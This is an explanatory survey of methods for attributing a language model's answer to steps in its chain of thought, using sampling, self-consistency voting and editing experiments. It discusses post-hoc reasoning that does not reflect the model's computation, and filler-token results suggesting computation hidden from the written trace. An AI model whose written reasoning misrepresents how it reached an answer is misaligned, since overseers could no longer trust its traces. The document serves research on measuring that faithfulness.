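# Attributing a Model's Answer to Steps in Its Chain of Thought by Sampling and Perturbation

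## What it means for an answer to depend on a reasoning step

Many current large language models, which are computer programs that predict text, write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, or trace. A trace usually restates the problem, computes some intermediate results, sometimes revises an earlier claim, and arrives at an answer. Step attribution is the attempt to find which parts of the trace the answer depends on. Sentences that affect the answer can look like sentences that don't, so researchers run experiments to tell them apart. In sampling, they have the model write many traces, or many endings to one trace, and compare the answers. In perturbation, they alter the text and check whether the answer changes.

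### How a model writes a trace

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and computes new probabilities from the longer text. The reasoning trace and the answer are both generated this way, so the trace is part of the input when the model generates its answer.

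How the program picks a token depends on a setting, the temperature. The network first gives each token w a score s(w), and the formula in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture turns the scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens w′.

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.73 at temperature T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 0.5. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token more strongly, and greedy decoding, the limit as T approaches 0, always picks it. At higher temperatures, the same question can produce a different trace on every attempt.

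A forward pass is one run of the network over a text. It gives next-token probabilities at every position, so it also shows how probable each token already in the text was, without generating new text. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because such products quickly become tiny, researchers add logarithms instead. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36 and a log probability of about −1.02. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) score pieces of a trace this way in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, averaging over tokens so that a long piece does not look improbable merely because of its length.

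The alternative is to sample rollouts, each of which continues the trace from a given point to a final answer. If 70 of 100 rollouts from some point end in the same answer, the estimated probability of that answer from there is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.05. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used 100 rollouts per sentence at a temperature of 0.6, on traces that averaged 144 sentences. A trace of that length needs 14,400 rollouts, while deleting each sentence once and running a forward pass takes 144 passes. The choice between methods depends largely on this difference in computation.

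*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in each interval. Anything the person will need later has to go on the board. Similarly, a model carries only its tokens from one cycle of the loop to the next. (Models do store internal values to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the text.) Changing the text may therefore change everything after it, which helps explain why altering it is a sensible experiment. The board can still mislead an onlooker, because the person may do several calculations mentally and write down only the result, or use private abbreviations that the onlooker would misread.

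### A short example

How many bits does the base-16 number 66666 have? A bit is a binary digit, a 0 or a 1, and each base-16 digit corresponds to a group of four bits. The correct answer is 19, because the number equals 419,430 in decimal, which lies between 2^18 (262,144) and 2^19 (524,288). Bogdan and colleagues published a case study of a real and much longer trace for this problem. The following trace is an invention, short enough to take apart by hand:

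1. It has five digits.
2. Four bits each gives 20.
3. The leading 6 is 0110, which starts with a zero.
4. Leading zeros do not count.
5. 20 minus 1 is 19.

### Validity, dependence and internal computation

Asking whether a reasoning step is good can mean three different things, and papers do not always distinguish them.

Logical validity depends only on the text. A step is valid if it is true and follows from the earlier steps. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for language models that judge reasoning, has the judge decide whether a step "causally follows" from the earlier ones, which it defines as being a direct logical consequence of them. Despite the word "causally", this judgment involves no experiment on the model that wrote the trace. Step 3 is valid, but the model might have answered 19 without it.

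An answer depends on a reasoning step if removing or changing the step's text would have changed the answer or made it less probable. A supporting step is one that passes a stated test of this kind. A step's validity doesn't determine whether the answer depends on it, since an answer can depend on a mistaken step and be unaffected by a correct one. *RFEval* (2026) therefore scores the internal consistency of the reasoning separately from its causal influence, and counts a model as faithful on a problem only if its reasoning is consistent and influences the answer.

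Faithfulness in the stricter sense is how well the written trace reflects the computation inside the network that produced the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines it for a toy case. Let e1 be the question, e2 the written intermediate step, f2 the operation that leads from e2 to the solution, and f the operation that leads directly from e1 to the solution. A stepwise reasoner outputs f2(e2) regardless of e1, while a skip-step reasoner outputs f(e1) and ignores e2. The two produce identical text on an undisturbed, consistent trace, so only an experiment that changes e2 while holding e1 fixed can distinguish them.

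Experiments that edit the reasoning text provide evidence about faithfulness, but they do not settle it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B chains of made-up facts to look up. When they edited a written step, the answer switched to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced the network's internal values at that step, the answer switched in 76.9%. Part of the gap may come from the internal technique itself, which had only an 83% success rate when applied to the underlying fact in the prompt. Still, a model can read an edited sentence and follow it even if it reached its original answer another way. Levy and colleagues make a related point with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the first five numbers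 to compute 42, but they do not reveal the formula it uses. A program that added 10 to every number it wrote would work just as well, and its output would depend on written numbers that don't mean what they appear to mean.

Sampling and perturbing the text measures how much the answer depends on a reasoning step. Any conclusion about the network's internal computation is an inference from that measurement and needs separate evidence.

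### Four interventions on one step

"Does step 3 matter?" still has no single answer, because there are several ways to take the step away.

| Intervention | Text the model works from | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the step and keep the rest | Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 | The answer, or its probability, with and without step 3 |
| Stop after the step | Steps 1 to 3, then a prompt to answer at once | The answer after step 3 and the answer after step 2 |
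| Change the step | Steps 1 and 2 and an altered step 3, followed by the old steps 4 and 5 or by new text | The answer before and after the edit |
| Continue without the step | Steps 1 and 2, from which the model writes on freely | Rollouts from the end of step 2 and from the end of step 3 |

Deleting step 3 would probably make it look useless, because step 5 still contains "19" and the model can copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested this tendency with correct reasoning that ended in a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) adopted the wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%, so the problem mainly affects experiments on small models. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues,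 2026) removes every step that gives the answer away before testing the others. On one set of mathematics problems, only 726 of 2,169 correct traces from the smallest model tested still led to the answer after this removal.

Deleting a step can also fail to show its influence when the reasoning is redundant. Step 4 mentions leading zeros, so a model could use it to work out what step 3 had established. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) concedes that a model with several sufficient routes to an answer would appear to be reasoning for show, because removing one step leaves the other routes open. Nikankin and colleagues found that interventions on single steps often had no measurable effect, so they delete groups of steps.

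Cutting the trace short removes the later text that causes these difficulties. The answer the model then gives is called a forced answer. After step 2 it would most likely be 20, and after step 3 it might be 19, which would make step 3 look decisive. But a truncated trace also lacks information that the model was about to supply. *CRoS* (2026) objects that truncation confuses the causal role of the reasoning with the loss of that information. It reports that when models were rewarded in training for answers that changed under truncation, the share of informative steps was 41% with one such reward and 31% with another, compared with 52% for models rewarded only for their final answers. A model that leaves its trace uninformative has to guess when cut off, so its answer changes easily.

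Stopping can also show only that the text so far is enough for the answer. The other interventions test whether the model needed that text. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses both. It finds the point in a trace from which a forced answer already matches the final one, then corrupts numbers on either side of it. With 20% corruption, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the corruption came before that point and in 95% when it came after.

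As an example of changing a step, suppose step 3 now reads "The leading 6 is 1110, which starts with a one." If the old steps 4 and 5 stay in place, the trace contradicts itself, and the result depends on how the model handles contradictions. If the model writes its own continuation, it may carry the error forward and answer 20, or it may correct the error. In both cases the edit is off-policy, because a competent model would be very unlikely to write that sentence, and the model may respond differently to a strange sentence than to an ordinary one. Milder replacements isolate particular features of a step. Nikankin and colleagues tried a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning but changes the wording, and a filler made of "Let me think..." and dots, which keeps only the length.

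The remaining option is to cut the trace after step 2 and sample many rollouts from there. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts reach 19, compared with 95 of 100 from the end of step 3. Step 3 has then raised the probability of 19 by 0.35. The model wrote all the text in this experiment, but some of the 60 successes will have happened because it wrote step 3 again in other words. The 0.35 therefore measures the effect of writing the step at that point, and understates how much the answer depends on the idea in it.

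### Choosing the unit and the outcome

A "step" is whatever unit the researcher chooses to score. Single tokens allow the finest edits (changing one digit turns 0110 into 1110), but most tokens mean little alone. Bogdan and colleagues prefer sentences, which are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) splits at blank lines instead, which still left hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than a thousand, in the traces of a model in its extended reasoning mode. Wei and colleagues let the user choose the unit and score sentences in the question as well as in the trace. The choice of unit can change the result. When steps 3 and 4 are separate sentences, either can still support the correction from 20 to 19 after the other is removed, but removing them together as a single paragraph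 leaves the correction with no justification.

One also has to choose which outcome to measure, such as the probability of the correct answer or of the answer the model originally gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the latter, and call a step's effect on it self-advantage. The two probabilities are the same for a trace that ends in the correct answer, 19. Had the model stopped at step 2 and answered 20, that step would have lowered the probability of the correct answer and raised the probability of the answer it gave, and someone looking for the source of the mistake would want to measure the second effect. Bogdan and colleagues instead measure how far the whole distribution of answers shifts. This captures every kind of change, but as Du and colleagues point out, it gives no direction, and shifts among irrelevant wrong answers can inflate it. Scoring exact wording is also a problem in practice,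 because "19", "19 bits" and "nineteen" are the same answer but have different token probabilities.

Even with the outcome fixed, a step can be necessary to the argument and still score zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in its trace. A step that works out one part of the expression is necessary to the derivation, but writing it does not raise the probability of the correct answer because the model was already certain to reach it. Likewise, if a model solved the 66666 problem on every attempt, step 3 would have a self-advantage of zero, even though editing that step might still change the model's answer to 20.

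## Self-consistency and what agreement between traces shows

The simplest sampling method has the model answer the same question many times from the beginning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It returns the answer that the traces reach most often. They meant it to improve accuracy, not to explain where an answer came from, and the traces need further analysis before they can help with that.

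### Sampling traces and counting answers

The prompt contains a few worked examples with written reasoning (eight for arithmetic), so the model writes out its own reasoning and finishes with "The answer is" and a value. The program samples m outputs at a temperature above zero and splits each into a reasoning path r_i and an answer a_i. It then discards the paths and takes a majority vote over the answers:

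chosen answer = arg max over a of Σ 1(a_i = a), where the sum runs over i = 1, …, m

The term 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if output i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a problem often has several correct routes to one answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. In one of their examples, the task is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B model left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. One sampled path subtracted both distances from 60, another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, and both got 25.

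The vote estimates P(a | question) = Σ P(r, a | question), a sum over every path r that could lead to the answer a. There are far too many paths to list, so the share of sampled traces that give a serves as the estimate.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to outputs that the model considered more probable. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, weighting by raw probability gave PaLM-540B an accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. Because raw probability favours short outputs, they also tried a length-normalized version, which averages over the K tokens of the output:

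weight = exp((1/K) Σ log P(t_k | prompt, question, t_1, …, t_(k−1)))

The weighted vote reached 74.1% accuracy, almost the same as the plain vote. The normalized weights were very close to one another, so the traces counted nearly equally. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model could not distinguish its correct solutions from its wrong ones well. Averaging the normalized weights for each answer, instead of summing them, reduced accuracy to 22.1%, because an average doesn't depend on how many traces reached the answer.

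The gains were large for 2022. PaLM-540B scored 56.5% on GSM8K with one greedy trace and 74.4% with 40 samples, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 went from 60.1% to 78.0%. Newer models have less room to improve. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) had a second model pick the most consistent answer from up to 15 traces by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, rose from 98% to 99.6%.

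### What the vote leaves out

Because the method sums over the paths, it scores answers rather than steps. Two sets of 40 traces with the same answer counts produce the same result, whatever the traces contain. Wang and colleagues use the question of whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States as an example. One sampled path put the population of Albany, Georgia at about 88,000 and that of Albany, New York at about 95,000, and correctly answered no. Neither figure is exactly right, but the path's vote counted in full. The vote also doesn't show whether the answer depended on those figures.

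Attribution requires keeping the reasoning paths, as some later methods do. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) merges the steps of many traces into a graph and favours the answer whose supporting steps appear in more of them. In one tied vote, the steps that weighed the evidence for one answer appeared in five to seven traces, while those for the other appeared in one or two. In another case, every trace gave the same answer, but some argued for it directly and others eliminated the alternatives. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the claims made in traces that share the most common answer, which can contradict each other about the reasons for it. Both methods measure how much the reasoning recurs from trace to trace, but a step can recur in every trace without affecting the answer.

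### Forty traces on one problem

Suppose a model writes 40 traces on the 66666 problem, and 26 of them answer 19. The majority vote returns 19. A researcher who wants to know whether the remark about the leading zero matters might then sort the same traces by whether they contain it. (These counts are invented.)

| | Answer 19 | Another answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the leading zero | 15 | 3 | 18 |
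| Does not mention it | 11 | 11 | 22 |

Of the traces with the remark, 83% end with the answer 19, compared with 50% of those without it. This gap of 0.33 is an association, and the remark may have had no effect on the answer. With so few traces, the gap also has a standard error of about 0.14. Collecting more traces would reduce that error but would not show whether the remark caused the gap.

Earlier text can influence both the remark and the answer. Suppose that 26 of the traces began by converting the number to decimal, which led all of them to 19, and that the other 14 multiplied five digits by four bits and answered 20. After reaching 19, the model is more likely to explain why the quick method gives 20, so the remark appears in 15 of the 26 decimal traces and only 3 of the 14 others. The remark makes no difference within either group, since all the decimal traces answer 19 with or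 without it and none of the others do. Combining the groups still produces exactly the table above.

The answer can even come before the remark. In the real trace that Bogdan and colleagues analysed, the model first worked toward 20, switched to a decimal conversion at sentence 13 and had derived 19 by sentence 41. The remark that leading zeros do not count came only at sentence 66, after the model had checked its arithmetic. If we counted mentions anywhere in the trace, we would attribute to this sentence an answer the model had already reached.

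Sorting traces can also miss important steps. Nearly all 40 traces would probably include the step that the number has five digits. If every trace includes a step, there are no traces without it for comparison, even if the model needed that step to reach any answer.

Fixing the prefix, meaning the text up to a chosen point, makes the comparison fair. If every rollout starts after "Four bits each gives 20", only random token sampling determines whether the next sentence mentions the leading zero. As in a randomized experiment, if rollouts that start with that remark reach 19 more often, differences in the earlier text cannot be the reason. The result applies only to that prefix, however, and the same remark might change nothing after a decimal conversion.

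Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, combine a fixed prefix with voting. They cut each trace partway through, have the model rewrite the rest, and give more weight to answers that the rewritten trace reaches again. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones. The weighted vote matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. The method scores answers rather than individual steps, because a single cut does not separate the contributions of the steps before it.

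### Does voting change how much the reasoning matters?

If voting favoured answers that the model had reached by reasoning, agreement would be some evidence that the written steps mattered. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, looked for this effect in four models on 100 GSM8K problems, using 1, 5 and 20 traces per problem at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta also had each model answer without reasoning. In this early-answering test, a trace scores 1 if its answer differs from the one given without reasoning and 0 if it matches. Mehta treats the average score as a measure of faithfulness.

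| Model | Accuracy, 1 trace | Accuracy, 5 traces | Early-answer score, 1 trace | Early-answer score, 5 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98% | 99% | 0.440 | 0.476 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81% | 86% | 0.260 | 0.212 |

GPT-5.2 gained 12 points of accuracy from voting, while its early-answer score barely changed. This is expected, because voting chooses among the answers without changing the traces. The average score should not depend on the number of traces, because the test scores each trace separately and every trace starts from the same prompt.

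The jump for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore needs another explanation. Mehta suggests that the model overthinks when it has to produce several paths and begins to doubt correct answers. A difference between the runs seems more likely, because the model cannot see its other attempts. Its prompt contains only the problem and a request to reason step by step. Some results were probably missing too, since an accuracy of 74.3% is impossible on exactly 100 problems.

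The limit of 1,024 tokens per trace also makes all the scores harder to interpret. When Mehta's program found no clearly marked answer, it took the last number in the text, so a trace cut off by the limit could still count as a vote. This may partly explain why three recent models scored only about 80% on grade-school problems with a single trace. The limit was the same for every number of traces, so it does not explain the jump by itself.

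*Pause and Reflect* (2026) gives an example of how truncation can distort a majority vote. On one competition problem, 15 of 16 traces hit the 4,096-token limit before reaching an answer. The last number in eight of them happened to be 1, so 1 would have won the vote, even though the only completed trace gave the correct answer, 501. In one configuration, truncated traces that ended on the same number supplied most of the winning votes in 37% of the questions answered incorrectly.

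Even without truncation, the early-answering test is a weak measure of whether the reasoning mattered. A trace that turns a correct direct answer into a wrong one scores 1. A trace scores 0 if the model could also have solved the problem directly, even if it did use the written steps. Early answers also depend on how the request is worded. When *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) used two wordings to request early answers from the same partial traces, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% in the final third.

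Mehta's results are still a reason to be cautious about agreement between traces. With one trace per problem, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini-3-flash gave the same answer with and without reasoning about three-quarters of the time. On such problems, 40 traces might all agree because the model would have given that answer without reasoning, so their agreement would not show that any written step supported the answer.

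### When traces agree on a wrong answer

Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, examined whether reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to agree, using 74,944 samples from 1,171 problems in five benchmarks. The main comparison ran two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning mode on and off. Each model uses the same network in both modes, so differences in training or size cannot explain the results.

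For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same. If n of the samples are wrong and n_a of those give the particular wrong answer a, this collision index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), where the sum runs over the different wrong answers.

For example, suppose six of eight traces on the 66666 problem are wrong, four answering 20 and two answering 21. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. It would be 1 if all six answered 20.

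Turning reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), with a median increase of 0.133. For the larger model on MATH-500, the index rose from 0.297 to 0.487, and the number of distinct answers fell from 542 to 334. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the sets of problems they got wrong differed between the two modes. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where the model had made at least two errors in each mode, and the index rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, and four of the original ten confidence intervals include zero, so the evidence lies mainly in the consistent direction of the change.

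Agreement was still a useful sign of correctness. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, so there were fewer problems on which concentrated errors could decide the vote. On MATH-500, agreement ranked a correct case above an incorrect one about 92% of the time for the smaller model with reasoning on, and 95% with it off. Althoubi also compared the plain vote with votes weighted by measures of confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. No weighted vote was significantly better than the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Wang and colleagues had similarly found no benefit from normalized weights.

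Agreement is less reliable on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples, many of them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. According to Althoubi's summary, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond cases in which its agreement exceeded 0.8. The figure is approximate because the samples came from a graduate course whose members had not recorded the exact model versions. When Ding reordered the answer options, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement must have come from a preference for certain positions in the list, which a trace need not mention.

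Voting can amplify a shared error of this kind. If a model gives the correct answer in 30% of its traces and one particular wrong answer in 50%, a vote over many traces will almost always pick the wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond problems for one small model and 65.7% for another. Overall accuracy still rose slightly because of large gains on a few problems.

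Forty matching answers are therefore not 40 independent confirmations of the reasoning. If most traces on the 66666 problem ended with the answer 20, the cause might be a step they share, such as multiplying five by four, or a tendency that isn't written in any of them. An experiment is needed to test whether a shared step caused the answer.

### Two meanings of self-consistency

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) extend "self-consistency" beyond agreement among sampled answers to any relation that should hold between a model's responses to related inputs. For example, two paraphrases of a question should receive equivalent answers, and a user's stated opinion should not change the answer to a factual question. Their definition also covers agreement between a model's descriptions of its own behaviour and its actual behaviour.

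They count chain-of-thought faithfulness as a case of this second kind. One test changes a factor in the question that the trace presents as decisive, then checks whether the answer changes as the trace implies. Suppose a model answers 19 to the 66666 problem in all 40 traces, and the leading zero in the first digit is the stated reason in every trace. Replacing that digit with F, which is 1111 in binary, removes the leading zero, so F6666 has 20 bits. If the model still answers 19, its answers are perfectly self-consistent in the sense of Wang and colleagues, but its behaviour is inconsistent with the reason it gave.

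## Editing the trace and watching the answer

The most direct way to test a reasoning step is to change its text and see whether the model still gives the same answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and many later editing experiments adapt one of them.

### Four tests from 2023

Their main model, from the AI company Anthropic, had 175 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from eight benchmarks, and the model wrote 100 traces for each question. The traces were short by current standards, averaging four sentences. After each trace, they prompted the model again for the single most likely answer.

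| Test | Edit | What the model does next | Measure | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the trace after a chosen sentence | Answers at once | How often the answer matches the original | A match suggests that the later sentences did not affect the answer |
| Adding mistakes | Put a mistake into one sentence and delete the rest | Writes a new ending, then answers | How often the answer matches the original | A change suggests that the model uses the trace |
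| Paraphrasing | Reword the beginning and delete the rest | Writes a new ending, then answers | Accuracy | A drop suggests that the exact wording carried information |
| Filler tokens | Replace the whole trace with dots | Answers at once | Accuracy | A gain over no trace suggests useful computation that the text does not show |

The first two tests look for post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes when its answer is already settled. Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of answers that matched the original against the position of the cut or mistake, and reported the area above that curve. A score of 0.44 means that roughly 44% of answers changed, averaged over positions.

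The scores varied widely between benchmarks. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model scored 0.44 for early answering and 0.52 for added mistakes. On the easier of two sets of grade-school science questions, it scored 0.02 and 0.07. Scores could be high even where the trace barely improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the scores (0.26 and 0.31) were the second highest. The traces must have made nearly as many answers wrong as they corrected.

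Added mistakes scored higher than early answering on all eight benchmarks, but some of that difference may be chance, because the model sampled a new ending after each mistake and a new sample can reach a different answer even when the text before it is intact. Sampling new endings after the unedited sentence as well would show how many of the changed answers the mistake caused.

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged. The language model that reworded the reasoning did not see the question, so it could not add anything that would help with the answer. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the benefit of reasoning did not come from information hidden in the phrasing.

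Adding dots did not improve accuracy either, even when there were as many dots as tokens in the longest trace. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned against extending this result to larger models, and newer ones do behave differently. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems without reasoning, adding filler text such as a list of numbers raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Some recent models can therefore do useful computation while processing text unrelated to the problem.

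### Model size and the accuracy objection

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes with a test that required less compute. They compared each model's answers with and without a trace, as Mehta later did. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six, it changed its answer more often than models of any other size, including the smaller ones. In a separate experiment on sums of two to sixteen numbers, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied.

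Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, questioned what this test measures. A weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without a trace, so the test counts it as completely unfaithful. To correct for such habits, they shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model, without a trace, still picked the same letter:

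normalized unfaithfulness = (share of answers that match with and without a trace) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

They applied both versions of the score to three families of openly available models. In the Pythia DPO family, which runs from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the original score fell with size up to 1 billion parameters and then rose, much as in Lanham and colleagues' results. Normalizing removed most of this pattern, because the smallest models had mainly been repeating the same answer letter. In the Llama 2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, unfaithfulness rose with size on both versions. Normalizing therefore undermines the result for small models but leaves the trend among larger ones.

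That remaining trend closely follows accuracy, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the normalized score across models and benchmarks, compared with 2.5% for the original score. Bentham and colleagues argue that a measure so closely tied to accuracy is too crude to capture faithfulness.

However, part of the correlation comes from the formula for the normalized score, which tends to give more accurate models higher scores. With four options, a model that always picks A scores 1/1, or 1. A model that always recognises the correct answer, with or without a trace, also has a perfect match rate, but when the options are shuffled, its letter stays the same only a quarter of the time, so it scores 1/0.25, or 4.

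The underlying objection holds even without the correlation. The size results show that larger models could answer more of these questions without written reasoning, but not how much those models used the reasoning they did write.

### Following, correcting or ignoring an error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, extended the added-mistakes test by also classifying what the model writes after the edit. They call their method continuation-based causal testing. They start with questions the model answered correctly in at least three steps, and change one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the trace. They then delete everything after that step and have the model continue.

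In one of their examples, a step says "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." The edit changes the 3 to a 7 and the total to 12. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Ignoring:** the model carries on as if the step were intact and answers 8.
- **Correcting:** it points out that the problem says 3, and answers 8.
- **Following:** it accepts the edited step and answers 12.

The main experiment produced 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter Google model. It covered GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Jia and Mu repeated it on two other models. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy without edits, then the share of continuations that followed the error.

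| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5%, 3.9% | 74.8%, 22.3% | 57.9%, 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3%, 12.4% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 40.1%, 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 38.5%, 5.1% | 52.4%, 2.7% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

Each model follows errors more often where it is less accurate. DeepSeek fits this pattern because it was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K and followed errors less often there. Jia and Mu call its results an exception because it followed errors less often on MMLU.

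The DeepSeek rates are much lower overall, which Jia and Mu attribute to training that encourages the model to check its work. The rates may also be lower because the edits were made in the short, numbered solution that this model writes after a longer block of reasoning. The model had probably reached its answer by then, and it could have copied that answer from the reasoning if the text was still in its prompt.

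Errors early in the trace also had more effect. Gemma followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those placed three-quarters of the way through. The size of a numerical error made little difference. Adding 1 to a number misled the model about as often as more than doubling it.

Two people independently labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations to check the classification. They agreed with each other in every case on whether the model had followed the error, and with the published labels in 96.2% of cases. All the mismatches came from BIG-Bench Hard, where the scoring program had marked correct answers as wrong. In a random sample of 25 continuations from that benchmark, the annotators found 6 that followed the error, compared with 11 under the published labels. The corresponding count for MMLU was 4 of 27, so the true gap between the two benchmarks may be much smaller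 than the table shows.

The split between ignoring and correcting is far less reliable. A keyword rule sorted many of the continuations, and another language model, Claude Haiku, judged the ones the rule left unclear. In one continuation, the edited step claimed that "not(True)" is true, but Gemma went on to calculate with the correct value and never mentioned the claim. Under the original instructions, this counted as a correction, but the human annotators counted it as ignoring the error. Haiku's judgments depended heavily on its instructions. When Jia and Mu had it use four sets of instructions to reclassify all 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error, the share labelled as ignoring ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The annotators reviewed 119 supposed corrections and judged that 86 of them ignored the error.

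### How much does task difficulty explain?

The benchmarks differed in both difficulty and type of edit. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed numbers and arithmetic operations. On the other two, they changed statements, for instance by asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. GSM8K might have had a low rate because it is easy, or because numerical edits are less misleading. To separate these explanations, they tested the missing combinations of difficulty and edit type, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the difficult task.

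| Share of continuations that followed the error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical edit | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text edit | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of edit misled Gemma more often on the harder task, by 61 percentage points for numerical edits and 12 for text edits. On Llama, numerical edits misled the model about 12% of the time on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic. The text edits failed as a test there because in 97.7% of cases Llama treated the false assertion as the final answer and stopped writing.

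Jia and Mu then combined 28,584 Gemma continuations in one analysis and attributed 98.8% of explained deviance to difficulty. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model fits the data. Here it equals −2 times the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed outcomes. A sequential partition begins with a model that gives every continuation the same chance of following the error. It then adds one variable at a time and credits each with the resulting fall in deviance:

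| Added to the model | Fall in deviance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of edit | 29.4 | 0.8% |
| Difficulty | 3,567.0 | 98.8% |
| Interaction (the effect of type varies with difficulty) | 13.8 | 0.4% |

These shares refer only to the deviance that the variables explain. The published error rates imply a starting deviance of roughly 32,000, so the three terms together explain about 11% of it, and most of the variation between continuations has other causes.

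The order of variables can matter in such a partition, because each variable gets credit only for what the earlier ones left unexplained. It made little difference here. When Jia and Mu entered difficulty first, its share was 96.7% and edit type's was 2.9%.

The definition of difficulty is a bigger problem. The analysis uses four levels: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BIG-Bench Hard, and multistep arithmetic. The top level contains only numerical edits, so the text edits to multistep arithmetic must be one level lower, with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard. The analysis therefore treats the gap between 18.6% and 64.5% as a difference in difficulty, although the task is the same and only the edits differ. That gap alone accounts for a deviance of about 330, over ten times the amount the analysis attributes to edit type in the whole dataset. Ranking multistep arithmetic as the hardest level is also odd, because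 text edits misled Gemma less than half as often there as on BIG-Bench Hard overall.
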